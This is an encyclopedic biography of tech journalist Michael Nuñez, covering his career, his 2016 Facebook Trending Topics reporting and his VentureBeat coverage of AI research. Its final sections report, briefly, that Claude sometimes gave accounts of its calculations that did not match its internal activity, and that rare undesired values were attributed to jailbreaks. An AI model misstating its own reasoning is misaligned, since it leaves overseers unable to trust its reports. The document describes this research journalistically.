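# Michael Nuñez: career and work as a technology journalist, from Gizmodo to VentureBeat

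## Career from 2009 to 2026, post by post

Michael Nuñez is an American technology journalist. He became known in May 2016 for his reports at the technology site Gizmodo on how Facebook chose the subjects in Trending Topics, the list of news it showed beside users' feeds. He drew attention again in 2023 by arguing publicly that reporters should write with AI. He had become editorial director of VentureBeat, a San Francisco news site that covers AI mainly for corporate technology buyers, early that year. Roush (2026) reported in *VentureBeat editorial director departs* on September 4, 2026 that he had left.

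That notice appeared on Talking Biz News, which tracks job moves in business journalism. Its short items supply most of the firm dates in Nuñez's career. Nearly everything else about the early years comes from Nuñez himself, in Big Valley Marketing's *Michael Nuñez, Editorial Director at VentureBeat*, a podcast interview from around September 2024 with the firm's Dave Reddy. He spoke off the cuff, in some cases about events roughly two decades earlier, and gave few dates, so several entries below are approximate.

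| Dates | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| By 2009 | Time Out Hong Kong | Writer, while an exchange student |
| After 2009 | Seoul | Travel writing |
| About 2011 | Ink | Assistant editor, in-flight magazine |
| Before 2014 | IBT Media (*Newsweek*) | Associate editor |
| From 2014 | *Popular Science* | Technology editor |
| By May 2016 to spring 2017 | Gizmodo | Technology editor |
| June 2017 to mid-2019 | Mashable | Deputy technology editor |
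| July 2019 to 2020 | Forbes | Associate editor |
| About late 2020 to early 2023 | Playground Global | Senior marketing manager |
| Early 2023 to about September 2026 | VentureBeat | Editorial director |

### Missouri, Hong Kong and Seoul

Nuñez started on his high school newspaper, where he wrote a column against the Iraq war and worked on an issue about student drug use, based on a survey the staff handed out in gym classes. According to Reddy's introduction, a story got him kicked off the paper. Nuñez said only that he could not be an editor in his final year, and that he thought the drug issue was one of the reasons. He conceded that the survey had been a bit unscientific.

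At the University of Missouri he worked on the *Columbia Missourian*, a university-produced newspaper that competes with the town's commercial daily. He covered the 2008 contest between Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton for the Democratic nomination, particularly the superdelegates, party figures who could back either candidate at the convention regardless of the primary results. *The Maneater*, a student paper, paid him ten dollars for an album review, and he remembers thinking he could do that for the rest of his life.

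Nuñez says he graduated in 2009. Thompson (2019), in *Ex-Mashable editor joins Forbes*, says he has a master's degree from Missouri's journalism school, with a major in magazine writing, while Roush says only that he graduated from Missouri. Thompson does not date the master's degree, so 2009 may be the year of that degree or of an earlier one.

While still enrolled, he went to Hong Kong as an exchange student, took one class in feature writing and spent most days at the offices of *Time Out Hong Kong*, the local edition of the city listings magazine. He worked there for Hamish McKenzie, who later co-founded the newsletter platform Substack. Afterwards he moved to Seoul and wrote about travel. He says he did this because his hometown papers, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Sun-Times*, where he had expected to work, were cutting jobs, and an American abroad could publish work and get paid for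 it far more easily than a beginner in the Midwest.

### New York: Ink, IBT Media and *Popular Science*

Nuñez wanted to write long features for *Esquire*, and he concluded that a magazine journalist had to be in New York. The first job he could get there was at Ink, a publisher of in-flight magazines, where he worked on the one for AirTran. He was 23, and Ink paid him $24,000 a year as a contractor. He pitched stories, commissioned artists and helped choose cover lines. By his account, about three months after he started, Southwest Airlines bought AirTran and made clear that it would use its own publisher in Dallas, so Ink's staff on the magazine should look for other jobs.

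He applied, more or less by chance, for a job as a technology reporter at the company that owned *Newsweek*, covering the New York start-up scene then nicknamed Silicon Alley. The job brought him into technology journalism, and nothing in his account suggests a prior interest in the subject. It is unclear when he started. Southwest completed its purchase of AirTran in May 2011, but IBT Media, the publisher of the *International Business Times*, did not buy *Newsweek* until August 2013. Either he stayed at Ink well after the warning, or he joined IBT before it owned the magazine, or his account leaves something out. He remembers a reporting job, while Talking Biz News later listed him as an associate editor at IBT Media. He could easily have held both positions in turn.

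Nuñez moved to *Popular Science* in 2014, according to Reddy. He became its technology editor and wrote for both the magazine and its website. Thompson adds that Nuñez edited the front of the book, the short items that run before a magazine's features. He began doing television work around then, and his portfolio page lists a 2015 segment on technology trends for *CBS This Morning*. He calls the *Popular Science* job a breakout moment, and it led to an invitation from Gawker Media.

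### Gizmodo and the collapse of Gawker Media

The British journalist Nick Denton built Gawker Media, a New York company, out of a handful of blogs from 2002 onward. The first was Gizmodo, which covered gadgets and technology. Gawker, which covered the media business and celebrity gossip, gave the company its name, and Deadspin (sports), Jezebel (women's issues) and Kotaku (video games) followed. The house style was fast and irreverent, and writers would publish stories that larger newsrooms left alone. This suited a reporter with inside sources for critical stories about a very large company.

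In 2012 Gawker published part of a sex tape featuring the wrestler Hulk Hogan, whose real name was Terry Bollea. Bollea sued for invasion of privacy, and in March 2016 a Florida jury awarded him $140 million. Two months later it emerged that the technology investor Peter Thiel had secretly paid for the lawsuit; a Gawker blog had written in 2007 that Thiel was gay. Gawker Media could not pay the award or post the bond it needed during its appeal, so it filed for bankruptcy protection on June 10 and put its sites up for auction. Univision, the Spanish-language broadcaster, won the auction in August with a bid of $135 million. It shut Gawker.com and ran the other sites as Gizmodo Media Group.

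Nuñez's Facebook reporting continued through the bankruptcy and sale. He features four Gizmodo stories on his portfolio page. The first two appeared on May 9 and May 16, 2016, weeks before the bankruptcy filing. The third came out on August 26, ten days after the auction, and the last in November, when Univision owned the site. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Gizmodo or Facebook, although Thiel sat on Facebook's board. Nuñez did not blame the sale for his departure the following year.

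### Mashable and Forbes

*Mashable hires Nuñez as deputy tech editor* (Roush, 2017) announced his next move on May 31, 2017. Mashable was another New York digital publisher, with a younger and more general audience. Nuñez replaced Damon Beres, whom the company had promoted, and started on June 12 under the technology editor, Pete Pachal. His main task was to oversee the daily technology coverage, whose audience Mashable said had more than doubled in a year. The job therefore involved a good deal of managing other people's work, which limits how much of the desk's coverage he can claim as his own.

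Thompson's 2019 notice says that at Mashable, Nuñez "led a series of investigations and breaking news stories" on three subjects, including complaints to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission about Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the security of Instagram's two-factor authentication. Two-factor authentication is meant to stop someone with a stolen password from taking over an account by requiring a second proof of identity, usually a code sent to a phone.

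The last was Amazon's purchase of Eero, a start-up that made home Wi-Fi systems from several small linked routers. Amazon announced the deal in February 2019 without disclosing the price. In April Mashable reported, from confidential documents, that Amazon had paid $97 million, less than investors had put into the company, so that many employees' shares were worth very little while senior executives did well. "Led" can mean reporting, editing or both, and for a deputy editor running a daily desk it may well mean editing. The notice does not establish that he wrote any of the three.

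He kept appearing on television, on Fox Business in 2018 and on a weekly Mashable technology show from Nasdaq's studios in 2019.

Forbes hired him as an associate editor that summer. Thompson's notice, dated July 1, 2019, listed a narrower beat than his at Mashable, covering Facebook, social media trends and changes in that industry. It presented the 2016 series as his main credential, in wording that reads like a company biography. Nuñez said he had changed jobs to try different voices and styles of reporting, and because New York was expensive and changing employers was the easiest way to get a raise. He stayed at Forbes for roughly a year, perhaps a little more.

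### Leaving journalism for Playground Global

In the first week of March 2020, Nuñez left New York, expecting to be away for two weeks. He had read projections that the coronavirus would kill millions of people and hit dense cities hardest. He said journalism had more or less been his identity until the pandemic made him rethink that. He says he quit because he had become disillusioned with a fragmented, polarized media and, above all, with readers who rejected well-supported facts outright. He had stopped believing that the usual remedy of publishing better evidence worked.

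Nuñez then saw a tweet advertising a senior marketing manager's job at Playground Global, a California venture capital firm. The firm invests in deep tech, or companies whose products depend on hard science or engineering. He applied on a whim while still talking to news publishers, one of which eventually offered him an executive editor's job. In the interviews he asked the partners why he had never read about some of the companies they had backed, such as Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, and Relativity Space, which builds rockets. He also pitched them his theory that after months of lockdown the public would be hungry for optimism about science, much as it had been in the years before the space race.

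The hiring took four to six months, which he found absurdly slow because newsrooms had previously hired him within days. He stayed about two years, so he must have started around the end of 2020.

Reddy introduces Nuñez as Playground's head of marketing. Roush, in his notices, calls him senior marketing manager, the title Nuñez himself uses for the opening he applied for. Senior marketing manager is better supported, though at a small investment firm he might have had both titles.

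### VentureBeat

Nuñez's return began in November 2022, when he tried ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had just released. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. With further training on examples and human ratings, such a model can answer questions, summarize documents and draft prose, but it can also state falsehoods just as fluently.

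Nuñez compared the experience to using Google for the first time. He was sure that AI would change storytelling, whether he worked for an investment firm or a newspaper. He also recalled with regret that his teachers had told him social media did not matter and only the fundamentals of journalism did. He then watched bloggers prove them wrong, and he did not want to be late to the next big change.

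Nuñez already knew Matt Marshall, VentureBeat's founder, and had been giving him friendly advice about headlines and missed stories. Marshall mentioned that he might soon need an executive editor. Nuñez ended up with two offers, one from VentureBeat and one from another deep tech investment firm. The investment firm would have paid much more and taken him back to the East Coast, where he wanted to live, but he chose VentureBeat, which would put him close to AI.

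Nuñez thinks he joined VentureBeat in February 2023, but the exact date is uncertain. *VentureBeat hires Nuñez as editorial director* (Roush, 2023) is dated April 1, which is compatible with a February start because trade notices often appear weeks after the event. Nuñez also says that in his first month he was invited to a panel on AI and the media at Microsoft's Silicon Valley offices, where his enthusiasm made him the villain of the evening. His portfolio page dates the Bloomberg article he connects with that panel to April, which fits a March start slightly better than a February one. He joined as editorial director, a different title from the one Marshall had first suggested, and Marshall himself was editor in chief.

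VentureBeat's staff page describes his job as leading its coverage of artificial intelligence and enterprise data. Besides editing, Nuñez wrote a lot. His portfolio page features seventeen VentureBeat stories from September 2024 to November 2025, seven of them from October 2025 alone, on subjects from OpenAI's product launches to Anthropic's research on its own models. He joined the board of the San Francisco Press Club, and he thinks the club wanted him partly because he would defend AI in front of other journalists. The conference organizer HumanX lists him in three sessions at its 2026 event in San Francisco, two about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and one about AI and human relationships.

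He was still reporting in the second half of August 2026. One story covered the launch of Origin, a service for storing and managing programmers' code, from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. GitHub, the dominant service of that kind, had a long outage the same day. eWeek's *Cursor Expands Beyond Its AI Editor With Origin Code Hosting* (2026) dates the launch to August 17, eighteen days before Talking Biz News reported that Nuñez had left.

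Roush's departure notice gives no reason and names no new employer, and neither Nuñez nor VentureBeat appears to have explained the departure since. His current work is not publicly known. VentureBeat's staff page and HumanX's speaker page still listed him as editorial director after the notice, but such pages often go months without updates, so they are weak evidence against a dated report. The notice repeats the list of earlier jobs from the 2023 hiring item almost word for word, so it provides a date for his exit but doesn't independently verify the rest of his résumé.

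Four weeks later VentureBeat advertised for an enterprise AI reporter, at a base salary of $175,000 or more, to write stories based on its monthly surveys of companies that buy AI. In the advertisement as Roush (2026) relayed it in *VentureBeat seeks an enterprise AI reporter*, the new hire will report directly to Marshall, and there is no mention of an editorial director. Marshall may have left that post empty or abolished it, though a founder who edits his own site might supervise this hire anyway.

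## The 2016 stories on Facebook's Trending Topics and the dispute over them

Facebook launched Trending Topics in January 2014 as a short list of news subjects in the top right-hand corner of its desktop site. It was separate from the News Feed, the main column of posts from friends and pages. Facebook described the subjects as "topics that have recently become popular on Facebook", which most people would have taken to mean that software was counting mentions. Nuñez, then Gizmodo's technology editor, reported that a small team of young journalists in New York also helped choose them. Facebook soon conceded that people played a larger part than it had disclosed, but it has always denied that they kept conservative news off the list for political reasons.

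### How a subject got onto the list

Facebook gave its fullest account of the feature only after the second of Nuñez's stories. In *Information About Trending Topics*, Osofsky, the company's vice president for global operations, wrote that software first looked for subjects that Facebook users were mentioning often and whose mentions had risen sharply over a short time. A separate program read the RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new articles) of selected news sites and suggested breaking stories. So a subject could reach the curators because news sites were covering it, before Facebook users had shown much interest.

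Curators reviewed the resulting queue and accepted a subject if it matched a real news event. The tag #lunch, for example, spikes every day around noon but never qualified. According to Osofsky, curators rejected about 40 percent of the queue, mostly as noise such as "braised" and "DVD". They called rejecting a subject "blacklisting". This removed the subject for a while, usually 24 hours, and curators reviewed it again if it was still popular afterwards.

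For each accepted subject, a curator assigned a category, such as sports or science, and wrote a short description. The facts in the description had to have been reported by at least three outlets on a list of more than a thousand. If most or all of ten major outlets were covering the subject as national or global breaking news, the curator also gave it an importance level, which made users more likely to see it. The ten included Fox News, the BBC, *The New York Times* and BuzzFeed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Release of Facebook 'trending news' guidelines raises new questions*. Software then arranged the list for each user, taking into account their location and the pages they had liked.

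Osofsky presented injection as a kind of correction. When a hurricane hit Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, the software might bring up "Baja" and "Cabo", and a curator would replace them with "#Odile", the name of the storm. But The Next Web's *Leaked Facebook manual shows editors have near-total control over trending topics* (2016) reported that the curators' manual also let them inject a new subject, provided it already appeared in their review tools.

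### The working-conditions story

Gizmodo's *Want to Know What Facebook Really Thinks of Journalists?* was the first of the four stories and mostly described what the job was like. Hot Air's *How Facebook's "news curators" decide which sites do, and don't, end up* (2016) quoted it on May 3, so Nuñez must be mistaken in dating it May 16, a week after the suppression story. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of news, also cited it on May 9 as a story from the week before.

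Five former curators spoke to Gizmodo anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Staffing firms employed them, rather than Facebook, and they worked in the basement of Facebook's New York office. Managers expected about 20 posts a day, timed how long each one took, and told curators not to mention Facebook on their résumés. Almost all the former curators came to think their real job was to train the software that would replace them.

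Some of this is ordinary contract work described by people who disliked it. Facebook said it paid its contractors fairly and would not comment on rumor or speculation. But the curators were right that they would be replaced, which happened less than four months later.

Politics came up only briefly. Managers gave the curators a list of preferred outlets, such as *The New York Times*, *Time* and *Variety*. The curators regularly avoided World Star Hip Hop and the conservative sites Breitbart and The Blaze, although nobody had explicitly told them to suppress these outlets. They often blacklisted a subject if fewer than three traditional news sources had covered it, but they could also blacklist one without much of a reason. The people Gizmodo interviewed said they had seen no sign of anyone abusing this power.

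### The suppression story of May 9

Within a week Nuñez published a much more controversial story, headlined *Former Facebook Workers: We Routinely Suppressed Conservative News*. Its main source was one former curator, a self-described conservative, who accused colleagues of keeping out stories about Mitt Romney, Rand Paul, the conservative conference CPAC and other subjects popular with the right, even when those subjects were trending among Facebook's users. The headline, however, reads like a confession by several people.

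The conservative curator had also kept a running list of subjects that colleagues had blacklisted or passed over, which makes the allegation stronger than a vague recollection. But the list recorded only omissions that one person had noticed and thought were wrong, and there was no matching list of left-wing subjects that had been left out.

Another former curator supported part of the account, telling Gizmodo "It was absolutely bias. We were doing it subjectively." Gizmodo reported that stories from outlets such as Breitbart, the *Washington Examiner* and Newsmax stayed off the list unless outlets such as CNN or the BBC had also covered them. Other former curators denied consciously suppressing conservative news. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook reveals its trending topics are curated by humans* (2016) described the suppression report as relying on a single anonymous individual. That is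 fair for the claim about particular subjects such as Romney, but the claim that curators distrusted right-wing outlets had more than one source.

Several curators said Facebook had told them to inject stories that were not popular enough to make the list, and that in some cases were not trending at all. They also said they had to clear stories about Facebook itself with several layers of management. On the suppression of conservative subjects, however, Gizmodo wrote that there was "no evidence that Facebook management mandated or was even aware of any political bias".

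Gizmodo also said it could not determine whether curators had treated left-wing subjects or sources the same way, which is the biggest gap in the story. A team that simply preferred large, established outlets would have passed over small left-wing sites as well as a good deal of conservative news.

### Four ways of reading it

Conservatives saw Facebook as a secret censor. In *Facebook's War on Conservative News*, published the same day in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, Trinko (2016) compared Facebook to a new town square and objected above all that the company had not been open about what it was doing. Senator John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the argument more carefully. He accepted that private companies may hold political views, but he wrote to Facebook that it was misleading the public if it presented the list as the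 work of a neutral algorithm while people were filtering it by viewpoint. Pointing out that newspapers also choose their stories doesn't easily answer Thune's argument, because newspaper readers know that editors choose them.

The former curators argued that people with their own opinions shaped Trending Topics, and that it was not a neutral machine. After the team was dismissed, another former member told Digiday that 90 percent of it had identified as liberal, including the copy editors, who effectively had the final say on subjects. The former member also said that stories from a source like Breitbart needed more backing from other outlets. This account is useful support, but its source was again anonymous and could be someone Gizmodo had already interviewed. Nuñez's later summary of the series begins with human control of the list and describes the suppression as his sources' allegation.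 The summary is more cautious than the 2016 headline and closer to the evidence he had.

Facebook denied the charge outright. Osofsky wrote that the guidelines forbade curators to suppress political perspectives or favor one ideology over another, that the company audited their work, and that curators could be fired for breaking the rules. In *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*, Stretch (2016), the company's general counsel, added that suppressing political content would run against Facebook's business objectives. That is plausible for a company that wants everyone as a customer, but it is little evidence of what an individual contractor might do.

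Many journalists were unimpressed for other reasons. Nieman Lab collected reactions from reporters who wondered why anyone had believed the list was neutral, or would want it to be. Nieman Lab's own article suggested that human editors' biases might even be useful if they kept hoaxes out. The Social Media Collective (2016), a research blog, listed the human decisions that go into such a feature, many of them made by the engineers who design the algorithm. On that view, removing the curators would still leave a lot of human judgment in place. Fact-checkers at Snopes doubted the sourcing and contrasted the May 9 story with the one before it, in which former curators said they had seen no abuse of blacklisting. Both accounts could be true if the conservative curator in the May 9 story was not among the five in the earlier one, but Gizmodo did not identify any of them.

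### Thune's letter and Facebook's review

Thune wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, on May 10. He asked who approved the list and whether curators had excluded conservative stories or injected ones that were not trending. He also requested a record of every story removed or injected since January 2014. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations*, overstated Gizmodo's reporting. It said several former employees had claimed that "the company routinely worked to suppress conservative viewpoints". Gizmodo had one main witness to the suppression, a contractor, and had said there was no evidence that management ordered it.

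Thune's letter also drew criticism. The trade site TVNewsCheck thought he had a fair point about misleading the public, but called his demand for the list of stories ridiculous and said he should now back off. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, also wrote to him with its concerns.

*The Guardian* published a leaked copy of the curators' guidelines on May 12, and Facebook then posted its own 28-page version. The guidelines did not tell curators to discriminate against conservatives, but they did show far more human control than Facebook's earlier phrase "lightly curated" had implied. According to Quartz's *Leaked documents show Facebook's trending stories are often hand-picked by humans*, *The Guardian* reported that the company had moved away from a purely algorithmic list in 2014, after critics said it carried too little about the unrest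 in Ferguson, Missouri.

The RSS feeds also partly reconcile the two accounts of injection. Osofsky could truthfully say that software, not people, identified every eligible topic, because a program read the news sites and suggested topics from them. A curator who added one of those suggestions could also truthfully say that nobody on Facebook was talking about it.

Stretch sent Thune the results of the company's internal review on May 23. The review found no evidence of systematic political bias, and it found that curators had approved liberal and conservative subjects at "virtually identical" rates. eWeek's *Facebook to Thune* (2016) reported that the analysis covered 3,000 decisions and that the only clear pattern was that curators boosted moderate subjects more often. Most of the subjects named in press reports had appeared on the list several times.

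As quoted in Fox News' *Will Facebook take conservatives' concerns seriously?*, Stretch also said curators had accepted subjects related to the 2015 and 2016 CPAC conferences but had rejected CPAC itself on the opening day in 2016. That was the day after the Super Tuesday primaries, and curators had already accepted at least 15 subjects about the Republican presidential race.

The comparison of approval rates offers limited reassurance because it covered only the last 90 days. The former curators Gizmodo interviewed had worked for Facebook between mid-2014 and December 2015, as Gizmodo Australia pointed out, so the figures covered none of their time there. Facebook also had no reliable logs from before December 2014. The complaint was about individual colleagues, and an average for the whole team would reveal little about one curator's habits. Stretch conceded that the review could not rule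 out isolated improper actions or unintentional bias.

A rule described in his letter helps explain what the conservative curator saw. Until July 2015, curators could not accept a subject unless the first 12 posts about it included one from a news organization, a primary source or a verified page or profile. Facebook acknowledged that this may have blocked or delayed subjects that major news organizations were not covering. A curator who followed the rule would have left some conservative stories off the list, and a colleague on the next shift could easily have taken their absence for hostility. The rule was no longer in force by the time of the 90-day sample, however, and it does not explain missing stories about Romney or Rand Paul, since every large newspaper covered both men.

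The evidence is therefore strongest for injection, which Stretch said curators had used more often in the past to make up for weaknesses in the software. He found no sign of a political purpose. A tilt toward mainstream outlets is also well supported. Individual curators may have deliberately suppressed conservative subjects, but the evidence for this is one person's list, and nobody has shown that Facebook ordered it.

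Thune was satisfied with Facebook's response. He said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations* that the system had relied on human judgment "more than previously acknowledged" and that his goal was transparency rather than regulation. Facebook retrained the curators and dropped its lists of outside outlets. It also renamed the "blacklist" tool "revisit" and the "injection" tool "topic correction".

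### The curators' dismissal, August 26

Three months later Facebook removed the curators. It announced in its *Search FYI* that the list would show only a subject and the number of people discussing it, with no written description. It said it had always hoped to automate the feature and was doing so sooner because of the feedback it had received that year. People would still check that subjects matched real events.

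Gizmodo's third story, the short *Facebook Removes Human Curators From Trending Module*, recalled the earlier reporting and criticized Facebook's review for its missing logs. It said it was unclear whether the curators had lost their jobs or moved to other projects. Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* reported that they had lost their jobs. Facebook told the team at 4 p.m. and wanted them out of the building by 5, with pay through September 1 plus two weeks. Quartz first counted 15 to 18 people. Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously* quoted a later count from *The Atlantic* of 26 people, including 19 curators and seven copy editors.

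The new system went wrong within two days. On Sunday it promoted an invented story that Fox News had fired its anchor Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Gizmodo Australia also found Beyoncé listed under politics because of an awards-show performance. The curators' preference for established outlets, which conservatives had taken for bias, had also helped, crudely, to filter out hoaxes, but Facebook had dropped both the outlet lists and the curators.

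### The fake-news story, November 14

Six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Nuñez published a story about the effects of his earlier reporting. Daring Fireball's *Facebook's Fight Against Fake News Was Undercut by Fear of Conservative Backlash* (2016) quotes the story and credits it to him, and the story's Australian edition credits Kevin Roose with additional reporting.

Two sources with direct knowledge told Gizmodo that Facebook executives had reviewed the company's products and policies that year to remove any appearance of political bias. Only one of them made the more serious claim that senior officials had heard about a planned News Feed update that would have identified fake news and hoaxes but affected right-wing sites most, and that Facebook shelved it. Gizmodo said the update might have had other faults.

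In an emailed statement, Facebook denied that it had built a News Feed change and withheld it because of its potential effect on one party. It did not answer Gizmodo's direct question about whether it had built an update that could identify fake news. A spokesman told Morning Consult that the allegation was not true. However, *The New York Times* had reported two days earlier, based on conversations with employees, that the Trending Topics affair had left Facebook unwilling to make changes that might look partisan. Facebook's fear of appearing partisan is therefore well attested, but the claim that it shelved an update still depends on one anonymous source.

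In January 2017, according to Quartz, Facebook changed the list again to take account of how many news sites were covering a topic, which curators had previously checked by hand. It also added a headline and publisher's name to each topic and gave everyone in a region the same list. Facebook closed the feature in June 2018. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, wrote that it had been available in only five countries and had produced less than 1.5 percent of clicks to news publishers on average. Gizmodo had called it some of the most precious real estate on the internet. CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) doubted that low use was the only reason for the closure, given how much trouble the feature had caused.

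### The leaks and the later reputation of the series

*Wired* reconstructed the affair in February 2018 in *Inside the Two Years That Shook Facebook—and the World*. According to the summary in TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Worried' About Fake News*, Benjamin Fearnow, a contract worker on Trending Topics, had sent Nuñez several internal memos. In one, Zuckerberg rebuked staff after someone crossed out "Black Lives Matter" on a company wall and wrote "All Lives Matter." Fearnow's bosses told him they had his chat messages with Nuñez and fired him. They also fired a second team member, who had "liked" the resulting story and was friends with Nuñez on Facebook.

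This explains how Nuñez got inside material from the team and why former curators insisted on anonymity. It does not identify the conservative who made the May 9 allegation, and there is no reason to assume it was Fearnow. *Wired* also concluded that after the story Facebook became wary of anything that might look like stifling conservative news, which fits what Nuñez reported in November 2016.

Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang revisited the affair in their 2021 book on Facebook, *An Ugly Truth*, and Nuñez describes his investigation as a central case study in it. In 2022, the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quoted a study that called the wider claim of anti-conservative bias political disinformation. That description is too strong for Trending Topics, because a former insider made the original allegation and Facebook admitted to a rule that could have excluded some of the same stories.

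Nuñez's biographies make further claims about the series. The Senate committee's own releases confirm the inquiry, though it amounted to a letter, a meeting and a written reply within two weeks. He credits the series with the elimination of the Trending team. Facebook's announcement supports the idea that the controversy hastened this, but the company had wanted to automate the work anyway. He also says the reporting entered the Congressional Record, the official account of debates in Congress, on multiple occasions, but he gives no dates or page numbers. The inquiry doesn't confirm this claim, because a committee chairman's letter does not automatically go into the Record. Biographies that call him "award-winning" do not name the award, and his long list of the series' effects includes no prize.

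## Reporting on AI companies and safety research at VentureBeat

### The site and its newsroom

Matt Marshall launched VentureBeat in 2006 to cover technologies that were changing business. Two years later he brought in Dean Takahashi to build GamesBeat, a channel about the video game industry. In 2016 VentureBeat began to concentrate on companies' use of AI, and in 2025 it made GamesBeat a separate company for an undisclosed price. In *VentureBeat spins out GamesBeat, accelerates enterprise AI mission*, Marshall described VentureBeat's readers as "enterprise technical decision-makers", the people who choose and run companies' AI, data and security systems.

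By his account, the business had grown without relying on outside capital. It had advertisers, published four specialized newsletters and held more than 20 events a year. Everyone who answered its monthly surveys was at director level or above in an organization with more than 100 employees, according to the October 2026 job advertisement that Roush relayed. The advertisement also promised that the new reporter would go on stage at the site's AI Impact events to interview the executives they wrote about. Such events bring journalists close to their sources, but they also give the publisher a commercial reason to stay on good terms with those sources.

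VentureBeat's readership shapes its articles. For example, Franzen (2026) covered an update to a tool for running AI agents in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, under a headline that ended with "What it means for enterprises". Nuñez included similar passages in his reports on research.

Under Marshall, Nuñez worked alongside Carl Franzen, the executive editor. In *Recipe Card*, a profile of the two men dated August 30, Gage (2026) called them two sides of the same coin and noted that they covered the same topics. It is therefore hard to tell from their titles how they divided the work.

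In November 2025 Marshall hired Karyne Levy, formerly deputy managing editor at TechCrunch, as managing editor. He called the job the central hub of the content operation (Roush, *VentureBeat hires TechCrunch's Levy as ME*, 2025). In MediaPost's *Karyne Levy Named Managing Editor Of 'VentureBeat'*, Marshall said he wanted the site to become a primary source because experts and companies could now publish directly to readers. AI companies publish their safety research this way, often with a plain-language summary, so a reporter who covers it has to add something to what the company has already published.

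### What he covered

Many of Nuñez's articles covered product launches. In May 2025 he wrote about Microsoft's release of more than 50 AI tools. At OpenAI's developer conference that October, he reported that ChatGPT was becoming an app store, and he wrote a second piece on an announcement he thought most people had missed. He wrote about Google's redesigned search box in May 2026 and about Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, that July.

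He also wrote stories about executives. In October 2025, the chief executive of Writer, which sells AI to large companies, told him that AI was tearing companies apart and blamed Fortune 500 leaders for mismanaging it. That diagnosis may be right, but it also suits Writer's commercial interests. The same month he wrote about the chief technology officer of the Japanese start-up Sakana AI, who was "absolutely sick" of transformers, the design behind most large language models. In November 2025 he wrote a feature on Alembic, a start-up that had just raised money and was running its own supercomputer to work out which business decisions cause which results.

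His research stories included one on Google DeepMind's November 2024 release of the code for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. Another covered a joint warning in July 2025 from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that they might be losing the ability to understand AI.

His April 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview covered both the model's launch and its safety. Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fast Company Middle East quoted VentureBeat's interview with Newton Cheng, who leads cybersecurity work on the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* cited a benchmark score of 93.9 percent from VentureBeat and called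 the result striking.

### Interpretability and the March 2025 article

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Developers can read all of these numbers, but that doesn't tell them what the numbers mean. Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Scientific American that a model's contents are so messy and entangled that pulling them apart takes a lot of work.

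In March 2025, Nuñez introduced VentureBeat's readers to Anthropic's method for tracing how a model reaches an answer, in *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually "thinks"*. The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a concept, and traced how one feature influenced another. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing the intermediate step changed the answer.

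Anthropic also reported that Claude selected possible rhymes before writing a line of verse. On some hard math problems, however, the model described a calculation that did not match its internal activity. This behavior was described in the headline as AI that "sometimes lies", but the researchers called it "bullshitting", meaning that the model made up its reasoning without regard for truth. Lying normally implies an intention to deceive, which this finding did not establish.

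Nuñez reported the method's main limits. It captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and analyzing the results took a lot of labor. He interviewed only Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher.

### 700,000 conversations and a "moral code"

A month later Nuñez covered *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of the values Claude expresses in ordinary use. The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies required interpretation rather than mainly facts. To protect privacy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations instead of a person and labeled the values in them. A value was any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to influence a reply. For example, if a user complained about a mismatched role at work and Claude suggested reshaping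 it, the label might be "personal agency".

This produced 3,307 different labels, which the researchers sorted into practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. Epistemic values, such as accuracy, concern knowledge. In a separate check, human reviewers found that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8 percent of the time.

VentureBeat reported in its headline that Anthropic had found "its AI has a moral code of its own". "Moral code" overstates the finding, because the values were mostly those expected of a good office assistant. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 percent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent), and transparency (17.4 percent).

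The phrase "of its own" is harder to defend, because Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the study found that its replies broadly fit that description. Values contrary to the training, such as "dominance" and "amorality", each appeared in less than 0.16 percent of cases. Anthropic thought the most likely cause was jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Huang and colleagues also based their definition of values on observable responses and made no claim about properties inside the model.

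A milder version of the headline would hold up. Anthropic's later study *Claude's values across models and languages* says that the company's constitution for Claude sets out the desired values at a high level but cannot anticipate every value that might emerge. Many of the 3,307 labels were therefore for values nobody had specifically written down. Nuñez's text was closer to this than the headline, since he gave the jailbreak explanation and said that Claude largely followed its training. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, although an editorial director has more say over them than most.

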